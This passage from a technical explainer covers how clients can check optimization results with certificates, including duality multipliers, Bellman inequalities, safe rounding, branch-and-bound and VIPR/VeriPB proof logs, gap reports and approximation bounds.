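To check a certificate, the verifier tests the plan against each limit, tests the multipliers against each decision's condition, and compares two totals. This takes about two multiplications for each nonzero number in A, and in a typical industrial model most of the numbers are zero. For 1,000 limits and 1,000 decisions, the check takes at most about 2 million multiplications.

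Solving takes more computation than checking. Dadush and colleagues cite a method whose worst-case running time is proportional to (mn + n³)L, ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the number of limits, n is the number of decisions and L is the number of bits of data. With 1,000 decisions, n³ alone is a billion. Solvers are usually much faster than this, but they are large programs that a client can't inspect, whereas the check fits on a page.

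Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time. But as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the number of arithmetic operations in that method grows with L, the number of bits in the data. Writing the same costs with more decimal places can therefore increase the number of steps as well as the time each step takes. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the numbers of decisions and limits. The ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of challenges for the 21st century was whether linear programming has such an algorithm.

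OpenAI released a paper with such an algorithm on 24 November 2026. Kalai (2026) describes it, along with other results on linear programming, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the algorithm is deterministic and the proof assistant Lean has checked the paper's key claims.

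For solving, this means the worst-case number of steps no longer depends on how many digits the numbers have. Everyday solvers may not become faster, since an algorithm with a worst-case guarantee can have a large fixed overhead. Theory and practice already differ for the simplex method, a standard algorithm that moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. Another of the OpenAI papers implies that no version restricted to exact corners can always finish in polynomial time. Huiberts sees limited practical relevance in this, partly because real simplex programs don't keep to exact corners.

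The new algorithm doesn't change the check. The number of operations in the check never depended on how many digits the numbers have, and the certificate has the same form whichever algorithm finds it. A client could in principle run the new algorithm instead of asking an adviser, but would then need to trust a more complicated program than the checker.

### Curved limits

Multipliers can also prove bounds when limits are curved, as limits on financial risk often are. Suppose two investments return 3 and 4 per unit, and an investor who buys x of one and y of the other wants the risk, √(x² + y²), to be at most 2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

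3x + 4y ≤ √(3² + 4²) × √(x² + y²) ≤ 5 × 2 = 10.

Buying 1.2 and 1.6 units gives a risk of exactly 2 and a return of 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, so this plan is optimal. MOSEK's *Duality in conic optimization*, a chapter from a solver company's guide to modelling, derives the version for any number of investments.

The general form is: minimise c·x subject to Ax = b, with x in a convex cone K. A convex cone is a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. Three kinds cover most applications:

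- lists of numbers that are all zero or positive, which give linear programs
- lists whose first number is at least the length of the rest, measured as in the risk example
- symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, which give semidefinite programs.

Proving a bound also requires the dual cone, which contains every s for which s·x ≥ 0 for all x in K. If y is a list of multipliers and s = c − Aᵀy lies in the dual cone, then c·x − b·y = s·x ≥ 0 for every feasible x, so no feasible plan costs less than b·y. The verifier's only new task is to check that s is in the dual cone. For a semidefinite program, this means checking that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

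Strong duality doesn't fully carry over. MOSEK gives the example of minimising z subject to x ≥ √(y² + z²), y ≥ x and z ≥ −1. The first two constraints force y to equal x and z to equal 0, so the optimum is 0, but the best bound provable with multipliers is −1.

A tiny change in the second constraint shows where the −1 comes from. If the constraint were y ≥ x − 0.001, the plan x = 501, y = 500.999, z = −1 would be feasible, and the optimum would drop to −1. The same happens with any positive number in place of 0.001, because x can be as large as necessary.

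Slater's condition rules out such gaps. It requires a strictly feasible plan, one that satisfies Ax = b and lies in the cone's interior. If such a plan exists and the best value is finite, the best bound equals the best value. For linear programs, any feasible plan is enough. Even when the two values are equal, there may be no optimal plan. For example, when minimizing x subject to 2xy ≥ 1 with x and y positive, x can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. An infeasible conic problem can also lack a Farkas certificate.

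MOSEK regards all these cases as signs of a badly formulated model that shouldn't occur in practice. But Jansson, in *On Verified Numerical Computations in Convex Programming*, cites studies that found 71% of the linear programs in NETLIB, a library with many industrial problems, and 32 of 85 semidefinite programs in another library to be ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data can make the problem or its dual infeasible. Rounding errors can make a solver's answer to an ill-posed problem meaningless, even if the problem has no duality gap. A feasible linear program with a finite optimum never has one. If the gap in a semidefinite problem doesn't close, the client can ask for a strictly feasible plan, which would at least rule out a failure of duality as the cause.

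### Decisions made step by step under chance

Some plans are rules, called policies, for choosing actions as events unfold. A Markov decision process models the problem of choosing a policy with a set of states, the actions available in each, and, for every action, an immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state.

Suppose the relief truck makes one trip a day and is either in good condition or worn. After each day there is a 20% chance that the whole operation ends. Each state offers two actions:

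- In good condition, the truck can carry a full load, for a benefit of 21, after which it has a 50% chance of being worn the next day. Or it can carry a light load, for a benefit of 14, and stay in good condition.
- When worn, it can go in for repair, for no benefit that day, and be in good condition the next. Or it can make a short trip, for a benefit of 10, and stay worn.

An adviser claims that no policy has an expected total benefit above 75 for a truck that starts in good condition. The certificate is a value for each state, here 75 for good and 60 for worn. The verifier checks that each state's value is at least the immediate benefit plus 0.8 times the expected value of the next state, for every action:

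| State | Action | Benefit now + 0.8 × expected next value | State's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Full load | 21 + 0.8 × 67.5 = 75 | 75 |
| Good | Light load | 14 + 0.8 × 75 = 74 | 75 |
| Worn | Repair | 0 + 0.8 × 75 = 60 | 60 |
| Worn | Short trip | 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 58 | 60 |

This condition is the Bellman inequality, and it bounds the expected benefit of every policy. For a truck that starts in good condition, under any policy, the value 75 is at least the expected benefit of day one plus 0.8 times the expected value on day two. The expected value on day two is at least that day's expected benefit plus 0.8 times the expected value on day three, and so on. Since the values are never negative, 75 is at least the expected benefit of the first n days, for any n. This holds even if the policy makes random choices or depends on everything that has happened so far.

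The policy "full load when good, repair when worn" gives equality in both states, so its expected total is exactly 75 and it is optimal. As with multipliers, worse values give a looser bound. Values of 80 and 64 also pass all four checks, but they prove only that no policy has an expected total above 80.

Checking takes far less computation than comparing policies one by one. With 100 states and two actions in each, the verifier tests only 200 inequalities.

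The 20% chance of ending also keeps the sums finite and rules out a subtle error. The error can occur without that chance, when the claim is about the probability of ever reaching the depot and a stranded truck stays stranded for good. A stranded truck then has probability 0 of reaching the depot, but the only condition on this value is that it equals itself, so a value of 1 also meets the condition. The error can't make an upper bound false, but a claim that a policy reaches the depot with at least a given probability needs extra evidence that the truck can't be stuck forever.

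Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed certificates for both kinds of claim in any finite Markov decision process. Standard algorithms can produce them with little extra work. The team proved the certificates sound in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, and built a formally verified checker, so users don't have to trust the large program that produced the result. They also added certificates to Storm, a widely used program for analysing such models, and used them to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark set.

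### Wrong signs and rounded multipliers

A correct certificate can fail verification if the solver and the verifier use different conventions. Some solvers only minimise, so an adviser might enter the truck's objective as −5x − 4y and get back the multipliers −3/4 and −1/2. A verifier written for positive multipliers would reject them. *Convex duality contracts for production-grade mathematical optimization* describes how widely such conventions vary between solvers, both for multipliers and for proofs of infeasibility, and sets out a single set of definitions for MathOpt, a modelling language Google developed for its own systems. A client without such a standard should fix one convention and test every condition, so that a wrong sign can lead to a false rejection but not to a false acceptance.

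Rounding is a more persistent problem. Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only about 16 digits, and stop once the conditions hold approximately. Jansson mentions a small whole-number problem that had a solution but that several leading solvers of the time reported as infeasible, because of rounding errors in the linear programs they solved along the way.

Suppose the adviser rounds the truck's weight multiplier from 0.75 to 0.7. The combined inequality is then 4.7x + 3.8y ≤ 19.8. But 19.8 is not an upper bound on the benefit, since one load has a benefit of 21. The multipliers are still nearly right, and there are several ways to get a true bound from them.

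One way to get a safe bound is to add the most the shortfall could be worth. The inequality leaves out 0.3x + 0.2y of the benefit. The weight limit allows at most 4 medical kits and the packing time allows at most 3 food kits, so the shortfall is at most 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. The safe bound is therefore 19.8 + 1.8 = 21.6. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) proves a general formula of this type.

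This repair works only if every decision that has a shortfall also has an upper limit. If the only known limit on each number of kits were 1,000, the bound would be 519.8. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) points out that with no upper limit, the correction is infinite and the bound is worthless. It therefore helps to include realistic upper limits in a model, even when they seem too obvious to state.

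Another repair is to scale the multipliers. Multiplying both by 5/4.7 raises the coefficient of x to 5 and that of y to about 4.04, which gives a safe bound of just under 21.07. Scaling needs no upper limits, but works only if the combined coefficients already have the right sign. *Solving Cutting Stock Problems via an Extended Ryan-Foster Branching Scheme* (2023) uses the same idea for a minimisation problem, where the multipliers must shrink instead.

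Another repair is to mix the faulty multipliers with a set that comfortably meets the conditions, such as 1 and 1. Here, a mixture with about 13% of the second set meets the conditions and gives a bound just under 21.14. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) lists a more elaborate method of this kind, project-and-shift, alongside the correction based on upper limits and a full solution in exact arithmetic. The errors in this example are deliberately large. With errors of one part in a billion, all three repairs would give bounds barely above 21.

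The repair must not introduce new rounding errors. The method in *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) sets slightly negative multipliers to zero, then adds up the weighted constraints with directed rounding, rounding every intermediate result in the direction that weakens the inequality. The resulting inequality may be a little loose, but it is always true. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes the same technique in a current solver.

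If the client wants the exact optimum, the adviser can convert the decimals back into fractions. Here 0.7499999 becomes 3/4, the closest fraction with a small denominator, and an exact check then confirms the bound of 21. If the check fails, the solver can repeat the calculation with more digits. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) develops this approach and lets the user choose how far from optimal the certified answer may be.

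Exact certificates are harder to get for conic problems. A plan x must satisfy Ax = b exactly and stay inside the cone, and correcting one can spoil the other. Lee, Papp and Varga (2025), in *Dual Certificates of Primal Cone Membership*, avoid the rounding step. They prove that a point lies inside a cone with a different kind of certificate, which remains valid when its values change slightly. It therefore tolerates small numerical errors, and a formula converts it into an exact solution. For bounds, *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) follows the same principle as the first truck repair. It verifies the multipliers with directed rounding and subtracts a penalty for all the errors. That penalty depends on a known limit on the size of the solution, so unbounded decisions are a problem here too.

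## Certifying whole-number decisions: solver gaps and proof logs

The truck's best load, with a benefit of 21, contains half a food kit. If the organisation sends only whole kits, 21 is still an upper bound on the benefit, but rounding down to three medical kits and one food kit gives only 19. Four medical kits and no food kits give a benefit of 20, weigh 24 units and take 4 hours to pack.

Multipliers alone can't close the remaining gap of 1, because their bounds also cover fractional loads, and one fractional load has a benefit of 21. A proof that 20 is the maximum has to use the fact that kits can't be split. Practitioners call a linear problem with some whole-number decisions a mixed-integer program.

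### Two percentages for one gap

Solvers usually report the gap as a percentage, which is commonly calculated in one of two ways. Dividing by the plan's value gives 1/20 = 5%, so the best load has at most 5% more benefit than this one. Dividing by the bound gives 1/21, or about 4.8%, so this load has at least 95.2% of the best benefit. The two percentages differ more as the gap grows. For a load of one medical kit, with a benefit of 5, the gap is 320% of the plan's value but 76% of the bound. A report should therefore specify which convention it uses or give both values.

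The percentage gap also depends on what the objective includes. If the objective included a fixed benefit of 80 for every trip, the same load would have a value of 100 and the bound would be 101. The gap would drop from 5% to 1%, although neither the load nor the proof had improved.

### Branch and bound

The relaxation's best load has 1.5 food kits, but every load of whole kits has either y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 2. Both cases exclude the fractional load, so the bound for each may be less than 21.

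If y ≤ 1, adding 5/6 of the weight limit to 2/3 of this new limit gives 5x + 4y ≤ 20 + 2/3, or about 20.67. A load of whole kits always has a whole-number benefit, so its benefit is at most 20.

If y ≥ 2, multiplying the time limit by five gives 5x + 10y ≤ 30. Subtracting six times the new limit, 6y ≥ 12, leaves 5x + 4y ≤ 18.

No load in either case has a benefit above 20, so four medical kits are optimal.

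Solvers apply the same step repeatedly, a method called branch and bound. They solve the relaxation of each case and split the case again if the answer is fractional. They drop a case if it has no feasible plan or if its bound is no better than the best plan found so far. During the run, the overall bound is the weakest bound among the cases still open, and the reported gap is the difference between that bound and the value of the best plan found.

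Just after the split, the truck's two cases have bounds of 20.67 and 18, so the overall bound is 20.67. A solver that didn't round this down to 20 would have to split the case y ≤ 1 again. With at most three medical kits, the benefit is at most 15 + 4 = 19, and with at least four it is at most 20. Since every split can double the number of cases, small improvements like rounding can save a lot of work.

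### Cutting planes

Another way to lower the bound is to add a constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies but the fractional optimum does not. Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, or cut.

Adding 1/8 of the weight limit to 1/4 of the time limit gives x + y ≤ 4.5. The number of kits is whole, so x + y ≤ 4, meaning that no load has more than four kits. This excludes the fractional load, which has 4.5. Now add half the weight limit to twice the cut:

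(3x + 2y) + (2x + 2y) ≤ 12 + 8, so 5x + 4y ≤ 20.

This proves the same result without splitting anything. In theory, cuts alone can solve any problem whose decisions are all whole numbers, but most practical problems need branching as well, so solvers combine the two.

### Writing the proof to a file

Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2017), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, introduced a file format for such proofs called VIPR. A VIPR file contains the problem, one or more feasible plans, the claim, and a list of derived inequalities. Four rules do most of the work:

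- linear combination: add up earlier inequalities with multipliers of suitable sign
- rounding: if the left side can only be a whole number, round the right side to a whole number
- assumption: introduce a constraint, such as y ≤ 1, that holds only in one case
- unsplit: if an inequality holds in two cases that together cover every possibility, conclude that it always holds.

Here is the branching proof for the truck in this form:

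| Line | Inequality | Rule | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y ≤ 1 | assumption | line 1 |
| 2 | 5x + 4y ≤ 62/3 | linear combination: 5/6 × weight + 2/3 × line 1 | line 1 |
| 3 | 5x + 4y ≤ 20 | rounding of line 2 | line 1 |
| 4 | y ≥ 2 | assumption | line 4 |
| 5 | 5x + 4y ≤ 18 | linear combination: 5 × time − 6 × line 4 | line 4 |
| 6 | 5x + 4y ≤ 20 | unsplit of lines 3 and 5 | nothing |

The checker recalculates every line in exact fractions. It also tracks which assumptions each line depends on and requires the last line to depend on none. Otherwise, a prover could derive a bound for one case and present it as a bound for all loads. If a case has no feasible plan, the lines for that case lead to a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1, from which any bound follows for that case.

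The cutting-plane proof needs only three lines: a linear combination, a rounding and another linear combination. Neither proof requires the checker to handle a search tree, whereas an earlier certificate, for the round trip through 85,900 cities, did.

A VIPR claim can also be a range. Proving that the truck's best benefit lies between 20 and 21 needs one derived line, the linear combination with multipliers 3/4 and 1/2. A client who only needs a certified gap therefore doesn't have to wait for a proof of optimality. When a solver ran out of time or file space, Cheung and colleagues could still check the bounds it had already proved.

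A long search doesn't always need a long proof. One proof file shrank from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes after a program removed the unnecessary lines. The solver had proved the final bound before it split the problem into subproblems, and spent the rest of the search looking for a plan that matched it.

### Wrong claims of optimality

Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) provide recent evidence in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* that solver output needs checking. Their method collects constraints that every feasible plan must satisfy, and repeatedly uses a second solver to find the best plan under the constraints collected so far. They tried several programs as the second solver on 1,786 problems. Proof logging showed that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had wrongly reported optimality nine times, on four of the problems.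 The exact mode of SCIP, an open-source solver, had returned four wrong results.

Gurobi works in floating-point arithmetic, and Ihalainen and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to numerical instability. Exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors but not programming mistakes, which probably caused SCIP's four errors. The team used a version of SCIP that predates the official release of its exact mode, so the current version may do better.

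Four problems out of 1,786 is a low rate, but a client making a single important decision can't tell from the solver's output whether theirs is one of the bad cases. Oertel explains that testing can't rule this out, because it gives no guarantee for untested inputs, and that formally verifying a whole modern solver remains infeasible.

Running a second solver is an easy partial check. If it finds a better plan, the first plan is not optimal. If the solvers agree, that is much weaker evidence of optimality, because both may have missed the same better plan.

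### SCIP's exact mode

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* presents the first official release of SCIP with a mode for solving mixed-integer programs exactly. This mode reads the data as exact fractions, because floating-point storage slightly changes numbers such as 0.1. For speed, it does much of the work in floating-point arithmetic with directed rounding, and calls an exact solver when the faster safe bounds fail. It can write a VIPR file while solving, which users can check with a C++ program or a formally verified checker.

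The solver's exact mode is much slower than its default floating-point mode. The SCIP team ran each problem in a MIPLIB benchmark set three times, with a two-hour limit. Of the 350 runs that at least one mode finished, the default mode finished 342 and the exact mode 161. The exact mode took about 11 times as long on average across these 350 runs. Much of the slowdown is due to missing features rather than exact arithmetic. When the team switched off every floating-point feature that the exact mode lacks, the exact mode took 2.6 to 3.6 times as long.

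The VIPR file leaves out an important step, presolve, in which solvers simplify the model before the search by removing redundant constraints, fixing decisions and tightening limits. SCIP's proof of the bound starts from the simplified model. A separate file lets the user check that the final plan is feasible in the original model.

Suppose a faulty presolve step added the constraint y ≥ 1, which requires every load to include a food kit. The best load would then be three medical kits and one food kit, with a benefit of 19. The VIPR file would correctly prove that no load in the simplified model has a higher benefit, and the load would also be feasible in the original model. Both checks would pass, but the client would still miss the load with a benefit of 20.

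The client can ask for a run without presolve, which will usually be slower. For problems with only yes-or-no decisions and whole-number data, a separate tool can certify the presolve steps instead. A checker for rewritten models, such as the one by Bai and colleagues, could in principle do the same for other problems, since presolve is a kind of rewriting. *A proof system for certifying symmetry and optimality reasoning in integer programming* proposes rules that cover presolve and the search in a single proof.

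### Certificates from a closed solver

Many organisations use commercial solvers that don't write proofs. Szeider (2026), in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*, shows how to build a certificate anyway. His program, Vorc, first uses Gurobi to find the best plan and its value. It then runs its own simple branch and bound to prove the matching bound, and gets the multipliers for each case from Gurobi.

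Vorc converts these multipliers to fractions with denominators of up to a million, repairs small mismatches using the upper and lower limits on individual decisions, and tests the result exactly. If the test fails, it tries again with larger denominators, up to 10^18. Vorc can therefore fail if Gurobi's answer is wrong, but it won't accept a false bound.

Vorc's files were on average 14.4 times smaller than those from SCIP's exact mode on 69 generated problems that both programs certified. The advantage shrank as problems gained constraints, falling in one series from 13 times with three resource limits to 1.8 times with twenty.

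Industrial problems were much harder for both programs. Each had one hour on a single processor core for each of 223 problems from MIPLIB. Vorc certified 14 that SCIP did not, SCIP certified 26 that Vorc did not, and both certified 7. Trying both is therefore worthwhile, but together they certified only 47. Vorc uses no cuts or presolve during its proof search, so it could be improved.

### Proof logs for yes-or-no decisions

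When all decisions are yes-or-no and all data are whole numbers, a more mature set of tools is available, built around the proof format and checker VeriPB. These tools can also handle whole-number decisions, because several yes-or-no decisions can together represent a whole number. For example, the number of medical kits can be written as a + 2b + 4c, where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. VeriPB's project page lists several kinds of solvers that can produce proofs in its format.

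The basic rules resemble VIPR's: add inequalities, multiply them, and divide and round. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, give an example that shows why rounding matters. Written slightly differently, it asks for five yes-or-no decisions that satisfy

- 2a + 2b + 2c + d + e ≥ 5
- 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 1 + d + e.

Since d + e is at most 2, a + b + c must be at least 1.5 and also at most 1.5. For whole numbers, the sum must then be at least 2 and at most 1, which is impossible. Multipliers alone can't prove this impossibility, because setting a, b and c to one half and d and e to 1 satisfies both constraints.

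The example also shows why these logs are harder to write than logs for pure logic problems. In pure logic, a solver can usually record just its conclusions, because the checker can find the reason for each by following simple forced consequences. In the example, nothing is forced before the rounding step, so the solver has to record the arithmetic.

Unlike VIPR, VeriPB also has rules for adding constraints that remove feasible plans but keep at least one of the best. Suppose the truck model had a separate yes-or-no decision for each of four identical medical kits. A solver could save time by requiring that kit 2 goes only if kit 1 goes. This excludes some feasible loads, so it doesn't follow from the original constraints. But swapping kits 1 and 2 turns any excluded load into an allowed one with the same benefit. The solver records the swap in the proof log, and the checker verifies that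 it always gives a feasible plan that is no worse.

VeriPB first fills in a proof's missing details and writes out a more explicit version, which a second program, CakePB, then checks. CakePB is formally verified, so a mistake in VeriPB might lead to a false rejection but not to a false acceptance. *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) describes another method, importing VeriPB proofs into Lean, which is useful when the result is one step in a larger mathematical proof.

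### What logging and checking cost

Writing a log is usually cheap, while the cost of checking it varies widely:

| Solver | Extra solving time for logging (median) | Checking time relative to solving time (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified hitting-set solver (Ihalainen and colleagues) | 10.7% | 588% |
| RoundingSat (Koops and colleagues) | 2.7% | 143% |
| Sat4j, cutting-planes version (Koops and colleagues) | 2.6% | 54% |
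| Sat4j, resolution version (Koops and colleagues) | 9.7% | 133% |

Some cases were much worse than the medians. For the hitting-set solver, logging at least doubled the solving time on a tenth of the problems, and the checker confirmed only 712 of 741 proofs within ten hours. For the resolution version of Sat4j, one check took 338 times as long as solving, mainly because that solver doesn't record which earlier lines each step uses, so the checker has to search for them.

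The two teams used different problems and different versions of VeriPB, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But Koops and colleagues put a lot of work into speeding up the checkers, and Ihalainen and colleagues expected their checking times to fall significantly as VeriPB improved. The 588% therefore probably reflects an early version of VeriPB rather than a lasting overhead.

A solver can also save time by logging less. Only the bound needs a proof, so Ihalainen and colleagues used Gurobi for most of the optimising and a proof-writing solver only to confirm the final bound. This combination solved 746 problems, compared with 716 when the proof-writing solver did all the work and 951 when Gurobi worked alone without proofs.

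The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for solvers of problems made up of yes-or-no decisions, has separate tracks for answers with certificates. Solvers normally have one hour per problem, a proof can be up to 100 gigabytes, and the checkers have five hours. If the checkers find a proof invalid, the organisers leave the solver out of the certified ranking. If the checkers run out of time or memory, the answer counts as uncertified.

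In the uncertified tracks, a false claim of optimality is discovered only if another solver finds a better plan. The organisers warn that they could not check every answer and that readers should treat some results with caution.

In the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, the best certifying solver, a version of RoundingSat, produced certified answers to 317 of 585 optimisation problems. Without proof logging, the same version solved 321, only four more. The overall winner, Local-PB, solved 369 but provided no certificates. Another solver, Exact, gave 297 answers with proofs, and the checkers confirmed 262 of them. Altogether the solvers wrote more than 5 terabytes of proofs, but only about 700 gigabytes belonged to completed proofs of optimality or infeasibility.

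### How to read a gap report

Suppose an adviser reports "benefit 20, gap 4.8%, time limit reached". A client can work through such a report in this order:

1. Ask for the plan's value and the bound, and recalculate the gap. Here the values are 20 and 21, so the report divides by the bound.
2. Find out why the solver stopped. A time limit doesn't invalidate the plan or the bound. If the report says "optimal", ask for the gap tolerance, because many solvers stop once the gap is small enough. In its tests on nonlinear problems, the SCIP team counted a problem as solved at a relative gap of 0.01%. On a budget of $50 million, that is $5,000.
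3. Test the plan in exact arithmetic, with every whole-number decision actually whole. Solvers accept values that are almost whole, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose a model says that shipments through a depot are at most 1,000,000 times z, where z is 1 if the depot is open and 0 if it is closed. A solver that accepts z = 0.000001 as closed can send one unit through a closed depot.
4. Ask which arithmetic produced the bound. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a reported gap of zero isn't a proof. A safely rounded bound costs far less than a full log and removes this doubt for that bound, though not doubts about the rest of the search.
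5. Ask whether the proof starts from the original model or from the model after presolve.
6. Find out what the checker takes on trust, and give it a copy of the problem that didn't come from the adviser.

The last step matters because checkers have bugs too. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a false certificate that the standard VIPR checker accepted. The problem was to maximise the sum of two yes-or-no decisions, so the optimum was 2, but the certificate gave the optimum as 1.

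The forgery misused an additional VIPR rule that derives an inequality from a known plan. A plan worth 1 proves that the maximum is at least 1, but the forged file used it to conclude that the maximum is at most 1. In the truck example, the equivalent would be presenting a load of three food kits, with a benefit of 12, as proof that no load has a higher benefit.

Wood and colleagues think an established solver is unlikely to write such a file, but a dishonest adviser could. Wood and colleagues' own checker translates the certificate into a logical formula and passes the formula to a general-purpose solver. They formally verified that the translation is correct.

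Some arguments also stay outside the log. *The Refutation Gap* (2026), which is about proving that logic circuits are as small as possible, relies on a symmetry argument that it asserts but does not log. The paper describes logging that argument as the right next step. A client should ask for a list of such arguments, because the checker's acceptance doesn't cover them.

### When a 1% gap is enough

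If a plan costs $200,000 and has a certified gap of 1%, a better plan would save at most about $2,000, which may be less than another week's work costs. With the same gap on a $50 million plan, a better one could save up to $500,000, so it is worth continuing the search.

If the packing times are estimates that could be off by 10%, closing the last 1% of the gap mostly fits the solution to errors in those estimates. The effort is better spent measuring the times.

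Cost bounds show which of two options is cheaper only if their ranges don't overlap. Suppose the best plan using the northern depot costs between 99 and 100, and the best plan using the southern depot costs between 103 and 104. Gaps of about 1% are then enough to choose the northern depot. If the southern range were 99.5 to 100.5, either depot could be cheaper. Many plans may also lie within the gap, and the certificate is no basis for preferring one of them.

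A full log is worth producing when even a small error would change the conclusion, most clearly in mathematics. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) proves one case of Chvátal's conjecture, a statement about families of sets, by solving a mixed-integer program. Earlier work had solved the same case without a certificate and estimated that a single certificate would exceed a terabyte. The new proof divides the problem into 38 parts, each with its own VIPR file. Checking all the files took 1,970 seconds of processor time, and the team separately checked that the 38 parts cover the whole problem.

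A proof log is also worth having for a claim that no feasible plan exists. Unlike a wrong claim of optimality, which still leaves the client with a plan that works, a wrong claim of infeasibility gives them nothing to test and could lead them to abandon a project or loosen a safety limit for no reason. Logs are worth having too when the adviser gains from a particular answer, or when someone may later challenge the decision, as in the allocation of donated kidneys.

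For everyday planning, an exact check of the plan and a safely rounded bound are usually enough. Both take little computation, and they work even on the many industrial problems for which current tools can't produce a complete exact proof in reasonable time.

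## Near-optimal answers: worst-case ratios and bounds for the case at hand

Many fast methods for hard problems come with a guarantee even though they don't prove that their answer is optimal. An approximation ratio guarantees that a procedure's answer is within a stated factor of the best one on every input, but this helps a client only if they know the adviser ran that procedure. An instance-specific bound is evidence about the particular answer the client received, and it holds regardless of who found that answer or how.

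### Five corridors

A museum has five corridors that form a ring, with corners numbered 1 to 5. A guard at a corner can watch the two corridors that meet there. The goal is to watch every corridor with as few guards as possible.

A simple procedure is to pick any unwatched corridor, put a guard at each end, and repeat until every corridor is watched. Suppose it picks the corridor between corners 1 and 2, then the one between 3 and 4, and the 4 guards now watch every corridor. The two corridors it picked share no corner, so no single guard can watch both, and the museum needs at least 2 guards. Four guards are therefore at most twice the minimum.

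A better bound uses all five corridors. Let x₁ to x₅ be the numbers of guards at the corners. Each corridor needs a guard at one of its ends, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and so on around the ring. Give each of these five inequalities a weight of ½ and add them up. Every corner belongs to two corridors, so the left side is the total number of guards, and the right side is 2.5. The total must be a whole number, so the museum needs at least 3 guards. Guards at corners 1, 3 and 4 watch every corridor, so this plan is optimal.

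The new bound also improves the guarantee for the old plan, even though the plan itself hasn't changed. With a lower bound of 2, the plan's 4 guards could be twice as many as necessary, but with a lower bound of 3, they are at most a third more than necessary.

### Why the factor is never worse than 2

The general problem, called vertex cover, is to choose as few points of a network as possible so that every edge (a line between two points) has a chosen point on at least one end. Suppose the procedure picks m edges and so chooses their 2m endpoints. These points cover every edge, because otherwise the procedure would have picked another one. No two picked edges share a point, so any cover needs a different point for each, or at least m points in total. The procedure therefore never chooses more than twice the minimum number of points.

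The m edges in this proof are also a certificate for the case at hand. A client who receives them along with the plan can check that they share no points, without knowing which procedure produced the plan.

If the adviser supplies no such list, the client can run the procedure, which takes one pass through the edges. Suppose the client's run picks 20 edges and chooses 40 points, while the adviser's plan has 31. The adviser's plan is also within a factor of 2 of the minimum, because it uses fewer points than the client's plan, which has that guarantee. The 20 edges also show that the minimum is at least 20, so 31 is at most 55% above it. Without either their own run or a bound, the client would need proof that the adviser followed the procedure, which is a separate problem.

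### Greedy choices

Suppose a relief organisation can open two depots and wants to reach as many of nine villages as possible. Depot A reaches villages 2 to 6, B reaches 1 to 4, C reaches 5 to 8, and D reaches 3 and 9. The greedy method always opens the depot that adds the most new villages. It opens A first, which reaches five, and then C, which adds two more, for a total of seven.

Greedy's shortfall at any step is the number of villages that the best choice of k depots reaches minus the number greedy has reached so far. Opening all k of the best depots would make up the whole shortfall, so at least one of them would make up at least 1/k of it. Greedy picks the depot that adds the most villages, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the shortfall. After k steps, greedy misses at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total. For two depots this is a quarter, so greedy reaches at least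 75% of the best total. As k grows, the missing fraction rises toward 1/e, or about 37%, so greedy reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for every k. The same argument works for any monotone submodular objective, meaning one that never falls as items are added and has diminishing returns, so that an item adds less when more is already in place.

A client can use the same reasoning to calculate a bound. Once A is open, B would add one village, C two and D one. Opening any two depots as well as A would add at most 2 + 1 = 3 villages, so no pair can reach more than 5 + 3 = 8. The greedy choice reaches seven, so it achieves at least 87.5% of the best total, better than the guaranteed 75%. The bound is exact here, because B and C together reach eight.

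### Cutting a network in two

The maximum-cut problem asks for a division of a network's points into two groups such that as many edges as possible join points in different groups. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm from the 1990s reaches at least 0.878 of the best number on average. (For maximisation, ratios are below 1.)

Each point gets a label of +1 or −1 according to its group. An edge whose ends have labels x and y counts as (1 − xy)/2, which is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The relaxation replaces each label with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions, and replaces xy with the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Giving the two groups opposite arrows reproduces any division of the points, so the relaxed optimum is at least as large as the best cut. The relaxation is a semidefinite program, so solvers can find its optimum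 efficiently and dual multipliers can certify it.

To turn the arrows back into two groups, the algorithm slices the space through the origin in a random direction and groups the arrows by side. Two arrows at an angle θ land on different sides with probability θ/180°. In *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) define the constant 0.878 as the smallest ratio of this probability to the edge's contribution to the relaxation, (1 − cos θ)/2. The minimum occurs at an angle of about 134°, where the cosine is about −0.689. Adding up all the edges shows that the average cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxed optimum, and therefore at least 0.878 times the best cut.

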